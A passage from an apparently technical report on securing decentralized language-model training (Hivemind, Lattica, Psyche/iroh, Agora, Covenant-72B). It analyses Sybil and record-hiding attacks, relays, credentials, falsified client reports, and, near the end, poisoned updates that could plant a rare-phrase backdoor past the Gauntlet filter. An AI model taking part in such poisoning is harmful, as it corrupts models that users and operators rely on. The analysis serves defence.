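Hivemind's DHT accepts *validators*, components that sign records before storage and check the signatures on other peers' records. None are enabled by default. A signature is useful only if peers reading a record know whose signature to expect. One solution is to include the owner's public key in the record's name, so that any peer can check the signature and reject an unsigned replacement, whatever its expiry time. Malicious peers can still withhold a signed record and claim it doesn't exist, as in the attack on IPFS.

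Lattica protects model weights in a similar way, by splitting each new version into blocks and naming each block by its hash. A peer can then download blocks from peers it doesn't trust and detect any change, but it must still get the list of hashes from a source it trusts. This method doesn't help a peer judge another peer's gradients, because nobody knows the correct hash in advance.

Hivemind's DHT also encodes its messages with msgpack instead of pickle, which avoids the flaw behind ShadowMQ.

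After the 2020 attack, IPFS began to protect long-standing connections and to limit how many contacts a peer stores from the same range of 65,536 IPv4 addresses, with a maximum of three in total and two in any bucket. The limit makes surrounding a peer more expensive because the attacker needs machines in many networks. However, it doesn't apply to peers found during a lookup, so an attacker can still use 45 identities on one machine to hide a record.

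*Finding friends and staying safe* (Mauve, 2022) describes a stronger restriction in Hyperswarm, another peer-to-peer library. A Hyperswarm peer's position in the DHT depends on its IP address and port, so generating more keys doesn't help an attacker choose a position. However, only peers with a stable address and port can serve in the DHT, which would exclude many home computers from that role.

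A peer can use **separate lookup paths**, running several searches that share no intermediate peers, so that one group of malicious peers can't mislead all of them. libp2p's security guide lists this as planned, and the original IPFS design recommended it. Kubo runs searches in parallel but combines their results in one list, which de Moura Netto and colleagues identify as a weakness.

**Identity puzzles and admission control.** A network could require each new identity to solve a computational puzzle. Sridhar and colleagues consider this insufficient, since an attacker who needs only 45 identities can solve 45 puzzles. Alternatively, a central authority could sign the identities it admits. De Moura Netto and colleagues rule this out for IPFS because it conflicts with an open, decentralized network.

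That objection is weaker for a training job, which usually has an organizer who chose the model and data and can also decide who takes part. The organizer could still unknowingly admit one person under several names, but an attacker could no longer create unlimited identities. Peers need to check admission in the DHT as well as when they exchange gradients. If they check only when exchanging gradients, strangers can't contribute false gradients but can still fill the DHT and hide admitted peers from each other.

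Trusted first contacts help too, especially if the organizer runs several on different networks and publishes their Peer IDs over a secure channel. A newcomer then reaches at least one honest peer unless the attacker blocks all of these contacts. The contacts don't protect later lookups, which rely on peers the newcomer has just discovered.

### Relays and hole punching

Many home and office machines share a public IP address with others on their network, through a router that performs *network address translation* (NAT). The router lets in replies to connections opened from inside the network but normally discards connection attempts from outside. Two peers behind such routers can therefore each reach the internet, but neither can normally open a connection to the other.

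Hivemind's guide suggests client mode for a peer behind a restrictive firewall. In this mode, the peer connects to others but doesn't announce that they can connect to it. This works as long as enough participants have public addresses.

Lattica uses libp2p's tools to connect two peers that are behind routers. Each peer first asks others to connect to it, which shows whether it is reachable from outside. A peer that isn't reachable connects to a *relay*, a machine with a public address that can pass messages between the two. The peers use the relay to exchange addresses and agree on a time to connect. In a technique called *hole punching*, both then open a connection at that time, so each router treats the other peer's packets as replies and lets them in. If this fails, the peers continue through the relay.

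Yang and colleagues report that hole punching succeeded in roughly 70% of attempts across various types of router, but do not say how many attempts they made. If eight home computers form a ring and each connection independently has a 70% chance of becoming direct, there is only a 6% chance that all eight connections will be direct, and on average two or three will need a relay. A ring runs only as fast as its slowest connection, so the relays' bandwidth could limit the whole job. In a user study of Lattica, 10 of 12 participants said that the system found and connected their machines without manual configuration.

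Lattica runs the Noise or TLS handshake between the two peers even when a relay carries the connection. The relay therefore has no key and can't read the messages or change them undetected. It can still see both IP addresses, when the peers communicate and how much they send, and it can delay or drop messages. Training traffic is regular, so a relay operator who sees a burst of about 256 MB at every update, for example, can guess the size of the model and how fast training is progressing.

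The DHT also exposes peers' IP addresses to others besides relays. Mauve notes that anyone who looks up a piece of content in a DHT can learn the home IP addresses of the people sharing it. Volunteers who announce themselves in an open training network are exposed in the same way.

### Lattica's speed

Yang and colleagues tested how many function calls Lattica could complete per second with 1,000 in progress at once. They used machines with four processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 10 Gbit/s network connections. The last two columns below follow from their results for 256 KB messages, since 1,000 of these carry as much data as the 256 MB gradient.

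| Connection | 128-byte calls per second | 256 KB calls per second | Data rate at 256 KB | Time to send 256 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 10,000 | 850 | 218 MB/s | 1.2 s |
| Same region, local network | 8,000 | 600 | 154 MB/s | 1.7 s |
| Same region, internet | 3,000 | 280 | 72 MB/s | 3.6 s |
| Between continents | 1,200 | 110 | 28 MB/s | 9.1 s |

The paper gives no latency figures. With 1,000 calls always in progress, a rate of 1,200 calls per second between continents implies an average of 0.8 seconds per call. This average includes time spent waiting behind other calls, so a single message on an idle connection should arrive much sooner.

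Yang and colleagues didn't repeat these tests with encryption off, so the results don't show how much overhead encryption added. They also didn't specify whether the connections used Noise, TLS or QUIC, so developers can't use the results to choose between the three.

The results suggest that encryption doesn't limit throughput for large messages. On the local network, Lattica used only about 12% of the available bandwidth, and it wasn't much faster on a single machine, with no network involved. Even if the cipher ran at a tenth of the 13.9 GB/s ceiling for AES-GCM used earlier, encrypting 154 MB/s would occupy about 11% of one core. For 128-byte messages, only a test with encryption off would show how much of the fixed work per message comes from encryption.

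## Psyche: connections addressed by public key

Psyche, developed by the AI company Nous Research, trains language models on machines spread across the internet. As in Hivemind and Lattica, a node's name comes from its key. Psyche also keeps a list of participants in a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

Nous Research has used Psyche for its own models. The first run, Consilience, was intended to train a 40-billion-parameter model from scratch. In a later run, 24 nodes did the final training of the 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*.

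### One update from sender to receivers

Psyche's nodes work on different data and have to share their updates at every step. Each node compresses its own update with a method called DisTrO and offers it to all the others, instead of using an all-reduce. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the sequence.

1. The program on the blockchain, called the *coordinator*, supplies a random seed that determines which data each node trains on. The node fetches its share and computes a gradient.

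2. The node adds the gradient to a running average of earlier ones and converts the result into frequencies, much as JPEG compression does with an image. It keeps only the strongest components. In the most compact setting, it sends their positions and signs but not their sizes.

3. The node packs the compressed update into a file, or *blob*, and announces the blob's hash to the other nodes.

4. The other nodes download the blob and check it against the hash.

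5. Each node decompresses the updates it has received and applies them to its weights. This happens two steps after the one that produced them, so nodes can keep training while the data travels.

Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* reports a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. If each update is a thousandth the size of the gradient, the 256 MB gradient from earlier examples becomes a 256 KB update. Each node in a 50-node run then receives 49 updates, or 12.5 MB in all, compared with about 500 MB in a ring all-reduce.

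Because Psyche leaves out the all-reduce, a malicious node that has been admitted receives every other node's individual update, whereas in a ring it would mostly receive running sums. Nous Research says participants can keep their data private by running their own data server, but the updates computed from that data still go to every other node. DisTrO discards most of the gradient, which should make the data harder to reconstruct, though that would need testing. This is hardly a concern for Consilience, which was trained on public datasets. Sending updates separately also lets other nodes check a node's work by recomputing it and comparing the results, which they couldn't do if they received only a sum.

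### Dialling a key

Psyche's nodes connect through iroh, a networking library from the company number 0 (n0). Several of its developers previously worked on IPFS or libp2p. Version 1.0 came out on 15 June 2026, according to Pinggy's *Iroh 1.0* (2026).

Iroh identifies each node by its 32-byte Ed25519 public key, called the *NodeId* (EndpointId in newer versions). To reach a node, a program gives iroh the NodeId, and iroh locates the node. The NodeId stays the same when the node moves to another network.

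Connections use QUIC, and the two nodes check each other's public keys during its TLS 1.3 handshake. They send these keys without certificates. Until version 0.34, iroh wrapped each key in a self-signed certificate, which required a lot of custom code to verify, as ramfox explains in *iroh v0.34*. The certificate added no security because no authority vouched for it.

Iroh's source code shows that the two sides make different checks. When node A dials node B, A checks B's signature on the handshake and rejects any key other than the NodeId it dialled. B also checks A's signature, but accepts any key because it has no expected NodeId to compare it with. The handshake establishes A's NodeId, and the application then has to decide whether to accept A. Anyone can generate as many NodeIds as they like, so without that decision Psyche would be as open to Sybil attacks as the libp2p networks.

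Using the key as the name also makes the key hard to replace. A node whose private key is stolen needs a new name, and every node would need one if iroh had to abandon Ed25519. Sufficiently powerful quantum computers could force that change, and could also decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. To counter the second danger, Klaehn's *Iroh post-quantum key exchange* describes an optional way of agreeing on session keys that should resist quantum computers and adds about 1 KB to the handshake in each direction. It protects the contents of connections but does not change the NodeIds.

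### From a key to an address

A NodeId contains no address, so A has to look one up. By default, B signs a small record with its private key and publishes it under its NodeId on a server run by n0. According to iroh's *DNS address lookup*, the record normally names only B's *home relay* (the relay B stays connected to), not its IP address. A finds the record through DNS, which also translates website names into addresses. A then contacts B through the relay, and the two try to switch to a direct connection.

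The server checks the signature before accepting a record, so an attacker can't publish a false one for B without B's private key. But the DNS answer that iroh's *Address Lookup* specifies contains only the relay and any addresses. A therefore appears to rely on the server and the DNS resolvers in between to pass on what B signed.

If one of them gives false information, A may contact an attacker's machine. That machine can't sign the handshake as B, so A breaks off before sending any training data. The attacker learns A's IP address and wastes some of A's time. The attacker could instead forward the packets to the real B. The handshake would then succeed, but only A and B would have the session keys, so the attacker would get no more information than a relay does. A changed entry in PyTorch's TCPStore is much more dangerous because the nodes there have no key to check.

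Hiding a record is easier than forging one. The attack on IPFS in which 45 identities made a record disappear doesn't work against iroh's default server, which isn't a DHT, but whoever runs that server can withhold any record. n0 also doesn't guarantee that its free servers will stay up. Operators can run their own server, and they can also publish the signed records in BitTorrent's DHT. Using the DHT removes the dependence on one server but brings back the risk that malicious peers will hide a record.

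Nodes can avoid the lookup with a *ticket*, a string that contains a node's NodeId, current addresses and relay. The ticket stops working when that node moves to another network or relay.

### A hash by gossip, the data from anyone

Psyche announces each update by *gossip*. Each node stays connected to a few neighbours, which pass new messages on to their own neighbours, so an announcement reaches the whole run without the sender having to contact every node. This works well for short messages but would be wasteful for the updates, so the announcement carries only a ticket with the hash of the blob, and each receiver downloads the blob separately.

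The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so a node can download an update from a peer it doesn't trust, as with Lattica's blocks of model weights. If A has announced an update but has a slow connection, D can fetch the blob from C, which already has a copy, and check it against the hash A announced. C can waste D's time but can't make D accept a false update. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent this, because an encrypted connection to C only proves that the data came from C.

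But D needs the right hash. Gossip passes through other nodes, and D's connection identifies only the neighbour that delivered the message. Unless A signed the announcement, that neighbour could replace A's hash with the hash of its own blob. *Democratizing AI* doesn't explain how Psyche ties an announcement to the node that made it.

Nodes that join late have a similar problem with the model. They can request its layers from several peers or download a copy from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, using a web address that the coordinator stores. Unlike a hash, a web address doesn't determine the content, so a node that downloads the copy has to trust whoever controls the Hugging Face account.

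### Who is on the list

Iroh leaves authorization to the application, and the coordinator's list provides it. After a handshake, a node can look up the caller in the list and close the connection if the caller isn't on it. According to the GPU cloud provider Spheron, Psyche identifies contributors by their Solana wallet keys, so the list must link each participant to a NodeId for this check to work.

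A shared list makes it easy to expel a node, because every node that reads the current list can refuse one whose entry has been removed. Nobody has to replace a shared secret or wait for a certificate to expire. The coordinator already removes nodes that enough others report as unresponsive. Presumably a large enough group of dishonest participants could expel honest ones by falsely reporting them, so it matters who is allowed to join.

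An organizer could get much the same protection by signing a list and putting it on a web server. The blockchain makes changes to the list public and can handle payment, which iroh's *Distributed AI Training at Global Scale* calls useful "when you need to pay someone and you don't know who they are". It records and enforces admission decisions, but someone still has to set the rules. If anyone with a wallet can join, one person can join many times using different wallets.

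Nous Research seems to have kept control so far over who can join Psyche. When it announced the test network, it said that it would screen providers of computing power centrally and gradually open the network to anyone. Individual runs could be open to everybody or limited to trusted participants. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* later described runs coordinated by Solana programs "with no human intermediary", but this refers to how a run proceeds once it has participants. The post doesn't say that the screening has ended. According to Spheron's 2026 guide, contributors must still meet a run's authorization requirements. The published runs are therefore weak evidence about how Psyche would cope with hostile strangers.

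Checking the list also takes processor time, because B learns a direct caller's NodeId only during the handshake. Klaehn, in *QUIC packet rejection in practice*, measured about 0.9 milliseconds of processor time on the receiving side for a new connection and a short exchange. When a connection comes through a relay, the relay reports the caller's NodeId in advance, and ignoring an unwanted caller took 0.03 milliseconds. B has to trust the relay's report to do this, but a false report can't get a stranger past the handshake. In another test, Klaehn sent an iroh node about 10,000 fake connection attempts a second. The node's throughput for genuine data fell from 16.2 to 12.6 MiB/s, and its processor time doubled.

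Admitted nodes can still send bad updates. Psyche assigns some nodes as witnesses to confirm that the others have shared their results. To check whether a result is correct, Nous Research has two nodes do the same work and compares their updates. Honest updates differ slightly because of rounding and because the nodes' copies of the model aren't quite identical, so the comparison has to allow some variation. An attacker could use that allowance to push the model gradually in one direction. Nous Research calls a practical implementation of this check an open problem.

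### The developers' figures and the missing one

All the published figures about Psyche's network come from Nous Research and iroh's developers. According to Nous Research, iroh connects two nodes directly in around 90% of cases, compared with 70% for libp2p. If every pair in a 50-node run had to communicate, about 123 of the 1,225 pairs would need a relay with iroh and 368 with libp2p. The comparison may be uneven because Lattica's 70% counted attempts at hole punching, while the 90% may include datacentre machines that didn't need it.

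iroh's account of Psyche mentions training runs of 30 to 50 nodes and five relays, which n0 hosts for Nous Research. Like Lattica's, these relays know which nodes are communicating but can't read the traffic, as iroh's founder points out in LambdaClass' *The Wisdom of Iroh*. The same account from iroh says that Psyche cut the bandwidth needed between machines from 10 to 1 Gbit/s. That is a much smaller reduction than the 1,000 to 10,000 times claimed for DisTrO. The two figures measure different things, since the connection speed a run needs also depends on how many updates arrive and how long each training step takes, but neither iroh nor Nous Research explains the gap.

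None of these figures measures the overhead of encryption. It would be hard to measure directly, because QUIC has no unencrypted mode to compare with. Klaehn's tests also lack an unencrypted baseline, but they do show that a handshake takes only 0.9 milliseconds of processor time. A node would therefore need about 45 milliseconds of processor time to accept connections from 49 peers.

The closest measurements for bulk data are of QUIC in general. *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) reports the processor time that a receiver needs for a 1 GiB transfer. Programs compiled to run directly on the machine kept the processor busy for only 68 to 92% of the transfer time, so something else was limiting the speed, and faster encryption alone would probably not have helped much. Programs compiled to WebAssembly, a format that runs in web browsers, kept the processor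 busy throughout, and faster encryption would speed them up.

Encryption probably adds very little overhead to Psyche. A full 1 Gbit/s connection carries 125 MB/s, and encrypting that would take about 1% of a processor core at the AES-GCM ceiling used earlier, or 9% if QUIC's small packets made encryption ten times slower. Nous Research reports that all communication between nodes in the Hermes 4.3 run overlapped with training. If so, encryption didn't lengthen that run, because the nodes encrypted and decrypted their updates while the GPUs were busy with the next step.

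## Agora: signed credentials for admitted nodes

Psyche's nodes consult a shared list to decide which peers to accept. Agora, which the company Pluralis Research described in July 2026, instead gives each admitted node a signed credential. The node presents this credential to every peer it connects to, and the peer can check it without looking anything up. A central service called the *Authorizer* decides which nodes receive credentials.

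### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis tested Agora in public from 14 May to 23 June 2026 by training an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, on 500 billion tokens of public web text. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them with consumer GPUs, and that about 60 were in the run at any one time. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting each time a node returned or left again.

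The run used pipeline parallelism with seven stages. *Workers* each held a copy of one stage, and *trainers*, which need no GPU, carried activations from one stage to the next. Contributors could only run workers in the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages and four workers in each middle stage. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage averaged 5% of their weights. Contributors sent their weights to Pluralis' workers, which calculated the average and sent it back, so a contributor who left suddenly couldn't disrupt the whole exchange.

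Contributors therefore exchanged activations and weights almost entirely with machines that Pluralis apparently ran, which makes the run a less demanding test of authentication between strangers than its size suggests. However, contributors shared the DHTs through which nodes found each other. If Pluralis used the same GPUs in the middle stages as elsewhere, contributors also supplied about 44% of the computing power during the steadiest part of the run.

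### Admission

A contributor starts Agora's client program, which sends the Authorizer an access token from the contributor's Hugging Face account. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, this token only identifies the account and needs no permission to read or change anything in it. The Authorizer can then apply four kinds of check, and the operator can turn each on or off.

*Capability.* A slow node delays its whole stage. For Pluralis-8B, a node needed an approved GPU model with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and latency of at most 80 milliseconds.

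The Authorizer checks that the node runs an unmodified copy of the client, because an altered one could send false gradients or weights.

Other nodes must be able to open a connection to a new node. Agora's contributors had to open a port to the internet, whereas Lattica and iroh can fall back on relays.

Every node authenticates itself, so Pluralis can bar a single node or all of one person's nodes. The client generates a key pair when it first runs. According to *Advanced*, Pluralis' guide for contributors, this key belongs to one Hugging Face account and a different account can't reuse it.

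The same guide allows five active nodes per account. At that limit, 12 accounts could fill all 60 contributor places, so the identity check doesn't rule out a Sybil attack. But the attacker would also need 60 suitable GPUs, or software that could convincingly imitate them. In the attack on IPFS, by comparison, one rented machine ran 45 identities.

The Authorizer assigns each new node to a stage that needs more workers, which keeps the pipeline balanced and makes it harder for an attacker to gather many nodes in one stage. The client downloads that stage's weights and waits in a queue, which limits how quickly nodes can join. When the run is full, the Authorizer rejects applicants without queuing them.

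The Authorizer rejected 99.98% of the 3.33 million requests it received from 612 IP addresses. It rejected 89% of those because the run was full, and most of the rest because they were malformed. Fewer than 0.5% failed for other reasons, such as an outdated or modified client, a closed port or an invalid token. These figures don't show how many people tried to join with altered software, and they can't show how many succeeded.

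### Checking software on someone else's machine

Avraham and colleagues don't disclose how the Authorizer recognizes unmodified software. If the client sends a hash of its own files, an attacker can run a modified client and send the hash of a clean copy instead. Requiring a fresh random number in the hash doesn't help, because the attacker can hash it along with the clean copy. The attacker could also pass the check with the genuine client and replace it afterwards.

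A private key is different because the attacker doesn't have it, so if the Authorizer requests a signature on a fresh random number, only the key's holder can produce one. The attestation described earlier brings software checks closer to this standard, because the chip reports what it has loaded and signs the report with a key the machine's owner can't extract. Agora's published design doesn't include attestation.

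Pluralis has acknowledged this weakness. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin described the code check in Node0, Agora's predecessor, as "a weak form of verification" and wanted to add checks on the work itself. The instructions in Pluralis' *node0* told users who saw "Verification failed" to undo any changes they had made to the code. For Agora, Pluralis' *Overview* lists defence against hostile peers as future work that is "not yet implemented".

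The check matters because other parts of Agora rely on the client being honest. When workers average their weights, each worker's contribution is proportional to the number of training samples it reports. A middle stage had about 16 workers, so if all reported the same number, each would contribute about one sixteenth of the average. A modified client that reported 15 times as many samples as each other worker would contribute about half.

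New workers are supposed to report zero for their first 500 steps, or about seven hours, while their weights catch up. But the worker's own software sets that zero, and Avraham and colleagues describe no independent check on it. The trainers have a count of the samples they sent to each worker, so Pluralis could compare that count with the number the worker reports.

### How two nodes authenticate each other

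Screening newcomers wouldn't help much if a rejected node could simply connect to the others directly. Agora's nodes therefore check one another.

1. When the Authorizer admits node A, it signs a credential containing A's identity, A's public key and an expiry time. Every participant already has the Authorizer's own public key.

2. A connects to node B, and each sends the other its credential.

3. B checks the Authorizer's signature and the expiry time. B now knows that the Authorizer admitted this identity with this key, but not that A is the node at the other end.

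4. A signs its handshake messages with its private key, and B checks the signature against the public key in the credential.

5. A checks B in the same way.

The Authorizer takes part only in the first step and when a credential needs renewing, so nodes with valid credentials can authenticate each other even if it is briefly unavailable.

Node A shows its credential to every peer, so an attacker can easily get a copy. If the attacker presents it to B, the Authorizer's signature is valid, but B then asks for proof that the attacker has A's private key. The attacker can't provide it, so B ends the connection. With Ray's shared token, a copy of the token would be enough to connect. An attacker who also steals A's private key can pose as A until the credential expires, or for longer if the key is enough to renew it.

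Suppose an attacker records everything node A sends to node B during a handshake, including the signature, and replays it to B the next day. Agora's handshake includes a safeguard against this, though Avraham and colleagues don't specify what it is. The usual choice is a random number that B generates for each connection and A has to sign. The replayed signature covers the old number, so B rejects it. A timestamp can serve the same purpose, but then the nodes' clocks must roughly agree, and B has to remember recent messages to catch a replay that arrives within the permitted time.

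If Pluralis discovers that A is malicious, it refuses to renew A's credential. A still has its private key and a valid credential, so B will accept A until the credential expires. Avraham and colleagues call the credentials short-lived but don't say how long they last. Each training step took about 50 seconds, so the workers averaged their weights roughly every 17 minutes. An expelled worker could take part in up to four more averaging rounds with a one-hour credential, or about 86 with a one-day credential.

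B also has to close existing connections when a credential expires. If it checks the credential only at the start, an expelled node can stay connected until the connection ends. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis could probably have acted sooner by telling its own trainers and workers to ignore the node, since they handled nearly all of the node's traffic.

An attacker without a credential could also connect separately to A and B and relay each node's credential and signatures to the other. TLS 1.3 prevents this because each signature covers the key exchange. Agora has the same protection if its signed handshake messages include the keys that encrypt the connection, or if the key in the credential also identifies the node in libp2p.

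Avraham and colleagues don't say whether either is the case, and they don't name the encryption that Agora uses. Agora's nodes communicate through libp2p, and the launch commands in Pluralis' guide use TCP, for which libp2p normally sets up Noise or TLS. The guide also describes each node's private key as "required for secure communication within the swarm". Agora therefore probably encrypts its traffic with Noise or TLS, but Pluralis' descriptions don't confirm which.

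### One signing key and one operator

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from an expelled node, and they need not overload the Authorizer. The run peaked at roughly 850 nodes. If each renewed its credential every ten minutes, the Authorizer would receive about 1.4 renewal requests per second, and it was already receiving more than one join request per second on average. An outage is the greater risk. If credentials lasted ten minutes and nodes renewed them only as they ran out, some would expire almost as soon as the Authorizer failed, and all of them within ten minutes. Nodes should therefore renew while the old credential still has more time left than the operator needs for a repair.

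As with any certificate authority, someone who stole the Authorizer's private key could admit their own nodes, and honest peers would accept them. Pluralis couldn't remove those nodes by refusing to renew their credentials, because the thief could renew them too. It would have to create a new key pair, send the public key to every participant and replace all the credentials.

The key is also hard to keep offline, because the Authorizer needs it whenever it admits a node or renews a credential, and the same service accepts requests from strangers. A common precaution is to keep a master key offline and use it to sign a temporary key for daily use. If someone steals the temporary key, the operator can replace it without distributing a new master key. Avraham and colleagues don't mention this precaution.

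Everyone in the run also had to trust Pluralis. The Authorizer could turn away any applicant or admit any number of Pluralis' own nodes, although Pluralis calls the run permissionless because anyone could apply without knowing the company. The credentials required little extra trust in this run, because contributors already relied on Pluralis for the software, the starting weights and the machines that did the averaging. This dependence would matter more in the leaderless system that Pluralis hopes to build.

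### Finding nodes that shouldn't be there

Pluralis can't log in to contributors' machines, so it watches the run through a program called the *Health Monitor*. This program joins the DHTs like any other node, regularly reads what the nodes have published there and saves a copy. Entries expire unless the node that published them renews them, so a current entry shows that the node was recently active.

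The Health Monitor compares these entries with the Authorizer's records. It can alert the operators if a node announces itself in stage 3 but the Authorizer assigned it to stage 5 or never admitted it. This check is a second defence if someone steals the signing key. Peers would accept a node with a forged credential, but the node would have no admission record unless the thief could also change the Authorizer's database.

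The Health Monitor also looks for forged reports. Trainers publish the model's current loss (its error on the training text) in the DHT, where any admitted node can write. A hostile worker could publish a very high loss to make the run appear to be failing. The Health Monitor accepts a loss report only if a trainer entitled to make it has signed it. It ignores the hostile worker's report and records the worker's identity so that Pluralis can bar that worker.

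Both checks depend on what nodes publish, so the Health Monitor can't detect an intruder that connects to peers without announcing itself. The peers have to reject it themselves. The monitor also can't tell whether an admitted worker has falsified its weights. Avraham and colleagues don't report whether the monitor found any unauthorized nodes or forged reports during the run.

Contributors' nodes send other measurements, such as GPU use, out to a separate server over an authenticated connection, so contributors don't have to open a second port that an attacker could try to exploit.

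### What Agora's protection costs

Pluralis chose the admission limits for speed and stability, though they exclude many potential contributors. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a worker might need up to 186 Mbit/s of bandwidth. In simulations, nodes with 50 or 100 Mbit/s failed to complete the weight averaging more often than those with 200 Mbit/s, and latencies above 80 milliseconds slowed training. Nodes in a datacentre would easily meet both requirements.

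Pluralis limits the joining rate because each newcomer forces the DHT to reorganize. When contributors joined, the number of nodes using the DHT doubled. Pluralis' own nodes then completed about 20% fewer reads and 60% fewer writes per minute, and each operation took roughly nine to ten times as long. Requests sometimes had to pass through contributors' high-latency nodes, any of which might leave before answering.

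Pluralis has since replaced the DHT. It tested the new design in September 2026 by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, according to its *What is Agora?*. Nodes now publish their addresses and progress in a central *Metadata Store*, according to its *Training Architecture*. Each node signs its records and sends them over HTTPS, and the store verifies the signatures. As with iroh's default server, strangers can't hide a record behind false identities, but whoever controls the store can withhold it.

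The new design also lets workers send activations to workers in the next stage without going through a trainer. Contributors therefore exchange much more data with each other than in the Pluralis-8B run, which makes authentication between them more important.

The Pluralis-8B run processed 4.2 tokens for each trillion operations that its GPUs could theoretically perform. That is 63% of the efficiency of a centralized cluster of H100s training a similar model. Pluralis' public dashboard labels the remaining 37% "protocol overhead". This includes the time GPUs spent waiting for data over the internet and the spare capacity that Pluralis kept in the middle stages in case contributors left, so it doesn't measure how much security slowed training. GPUs in the middle stages were busy only 42 to 50% of the time.

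Avraham and colleagues didn't measure the overhead of credentials or encryption, which would have required repeating part of the run with both turned off. The processor time was probably small. A typical contributor handled about 80 samples per minute, each with a forward and a backward request. Even if every request needed a new handshake, and each handshake took the 0.9 milliseconds that Klaehn measured for iroh, the handshakes would use about 0.2% of one processor core. After compression, the requests and replies carried roughly 6 MB/s. Encrypting and decrypting them at a tenth of the maximum AES-GCM throughput used earlier would take another 0.4% of a core.

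Handshake delays could be more noticeable. A round trip took up to 80 milliseconds, and a typical worker in the middle stages already waited 139 milliseconds for each batch of data. Authenticating again for every request could lengthen that wait by more than half, even with only one additional round trip. Nodes that keep their connections open incur this delay only once per connection.

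## Covenant-72B and a cross-institution system: updates without direct peer links

Agora's nodes connect directly to each other, so they check each other's credentials. Two other systems from 2026 avoid direct connections. In Covenant-72B, strangers trained a 72-billion-parameter language model by uploading their updates to cloud storage for the others to download. A group of universities built a system that sends updates to a central server instead. Participants in both systems only make outgoing connections, so they don't have to open a port to the internet, but they depend on a third party to relay their updates.

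### Updates left in storage

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on about 1.1 trillion tokens that anyone could join without approval. Participants needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs to be competitive. Up to 20 peers contributed to each model update, with an average of 16.9.

Peers register on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens, and each gets an identifier called a UID. At least 70 UIDs contributed over the training run. The paper treats this as a lower bound on the number of participants because a UID can pass from one participant to another. But one person can also hold several UIDs, so there could have been fewer participants than UIDs.

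Each round of training has four steps.

1. All peers start from the same weights and train separately for 30 steps. Each then subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get a *pseudo-gradient*, which it compresses.

2. The peer uploads the result to its own storage area, or *bucket*, on Cloudflare's R2 service. It has already posted the bucket's location and a key for reading it on the blockchain.

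3. A *validator*, a participant that has put up tokens as a deposit, scores the updates and publishes a list of those to use.

4. Every peer downloads the listed updates and averages them. All peers should then have the same new weights.

The read keys are public, so anyone can download the updates, as Learn Bittensor points out, but overwriting them requires a key with write access. According to Cloudflare's *Authentication*, a bucket's owner can create a read-only key and limit it to chosen buckets. A peer that posted a read-and-write key by mistake would let strangers replace its updates.

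The owner can still replace an update after the validator has scored it. The storage service records when each file arrived, and peers are supposed to ignore anything uploaded outside a short window, so peers that check the time should notice a late replacement. Hashes in the validator's list, like those that Psyche's nodes announce, would be a stronger safeguard, but the Covenant-72B paper doesn't describe any.

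R2 protects transfers with TLS and encrypts stored files with AES-256, but Cloudflare's *Data security* states that the company manages the storage keys. Cloudflare could therefore read or alter an update. Reading it would gain Cloudflare nothing because the updates and the training text are public. The main concern is alteration, which receivers could detect if the sender signed the update.

### How the validator filters updates

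The filter is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it in an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. To test an update Δ, the validator computes

*L*(θ) − *L*(θ − βΔ)

on a small sample of text, where *L* is the model's loss, θ its current weights and β a small step size. A positive result means that the update improved the model. The results vary widely between rounds, and the validator has time to test only some peers, five per round in the 2025 run. It therefore ranks the tested peers against each other and keeps a running rating for each.

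Public updates are easy to copy, so a peer could try to earn tokens by resubmitting someone else's work. To discourage this, the validator assigns data to each peer and checks whether the peer's update improves the model more on that data than on other text, which a copied update usually doesn't.

The validator also checks more peers using tests that need less computation. It verifies that an update arrived on time, has the right format and comes from a peer whose model matches the validator's. In the 2025 design, each failure cuts one component of the peer's score by a quarter, so five in a row remove about three quarters of that component. Covenant-72B also scales updates relative to their median size, which stops a peer from dominating the average by sending very large values.

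An update can pass all these tests and still be malicious. For example, it might improve the model on ordinary text while training it to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input. The 2025 paper acknowledges that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behavior, and that a bad update can enter the average before the validator lowers its sender's score.

Someone with enough GPUs could also take several of the 20 places under different UIDs. In the 2025 design, rewards grow with the square of a peer's margin above the lowest score, so two peers with half the margin each together earn half as much as one with the full margin. This discourages people who want tokens from splitting up their GPUs, but not people who want to corrupt the model.

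The validator with the largest deposit has considerable power because it chooses the contributors and supplies the saved weights that new peers start from. *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from Covenant AI, the company behind the run, describes how peers fell out of step when a validator became unstable, for instance by running out of memory.

The blockchain may be another point of control. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping authority over the supposedly decentralized network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied one of the charges, that he had suspended token payments, and said he had no power to do so.

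### What 146-fold compression does to encryption

Covenant-72B divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each value takes 2 bits and its position in the block takes 12, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values in 32-bit precision would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. For the whole model, this shrinks one update from 291 GB to 2 GB. Each peer keeps what it didn't send and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient, so most of that information isn't permanently lost.

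The data a peer must encrypt and decrypt shrinks by a factor of less than 146, because each peer downloads every other contributor's update separately, as in Psyche, rather than as a running sum. The table compares the two methods for 20 peers, using the earlier sections' ceiling of 13.9 GB/s for AES-GCM on one core.

| Per peer and round | Ring all-reduce, 32-bit values | Storage, compressed updates |
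|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 553 GB | 2 GB |
| Data received | 553 GB | 38 GB |
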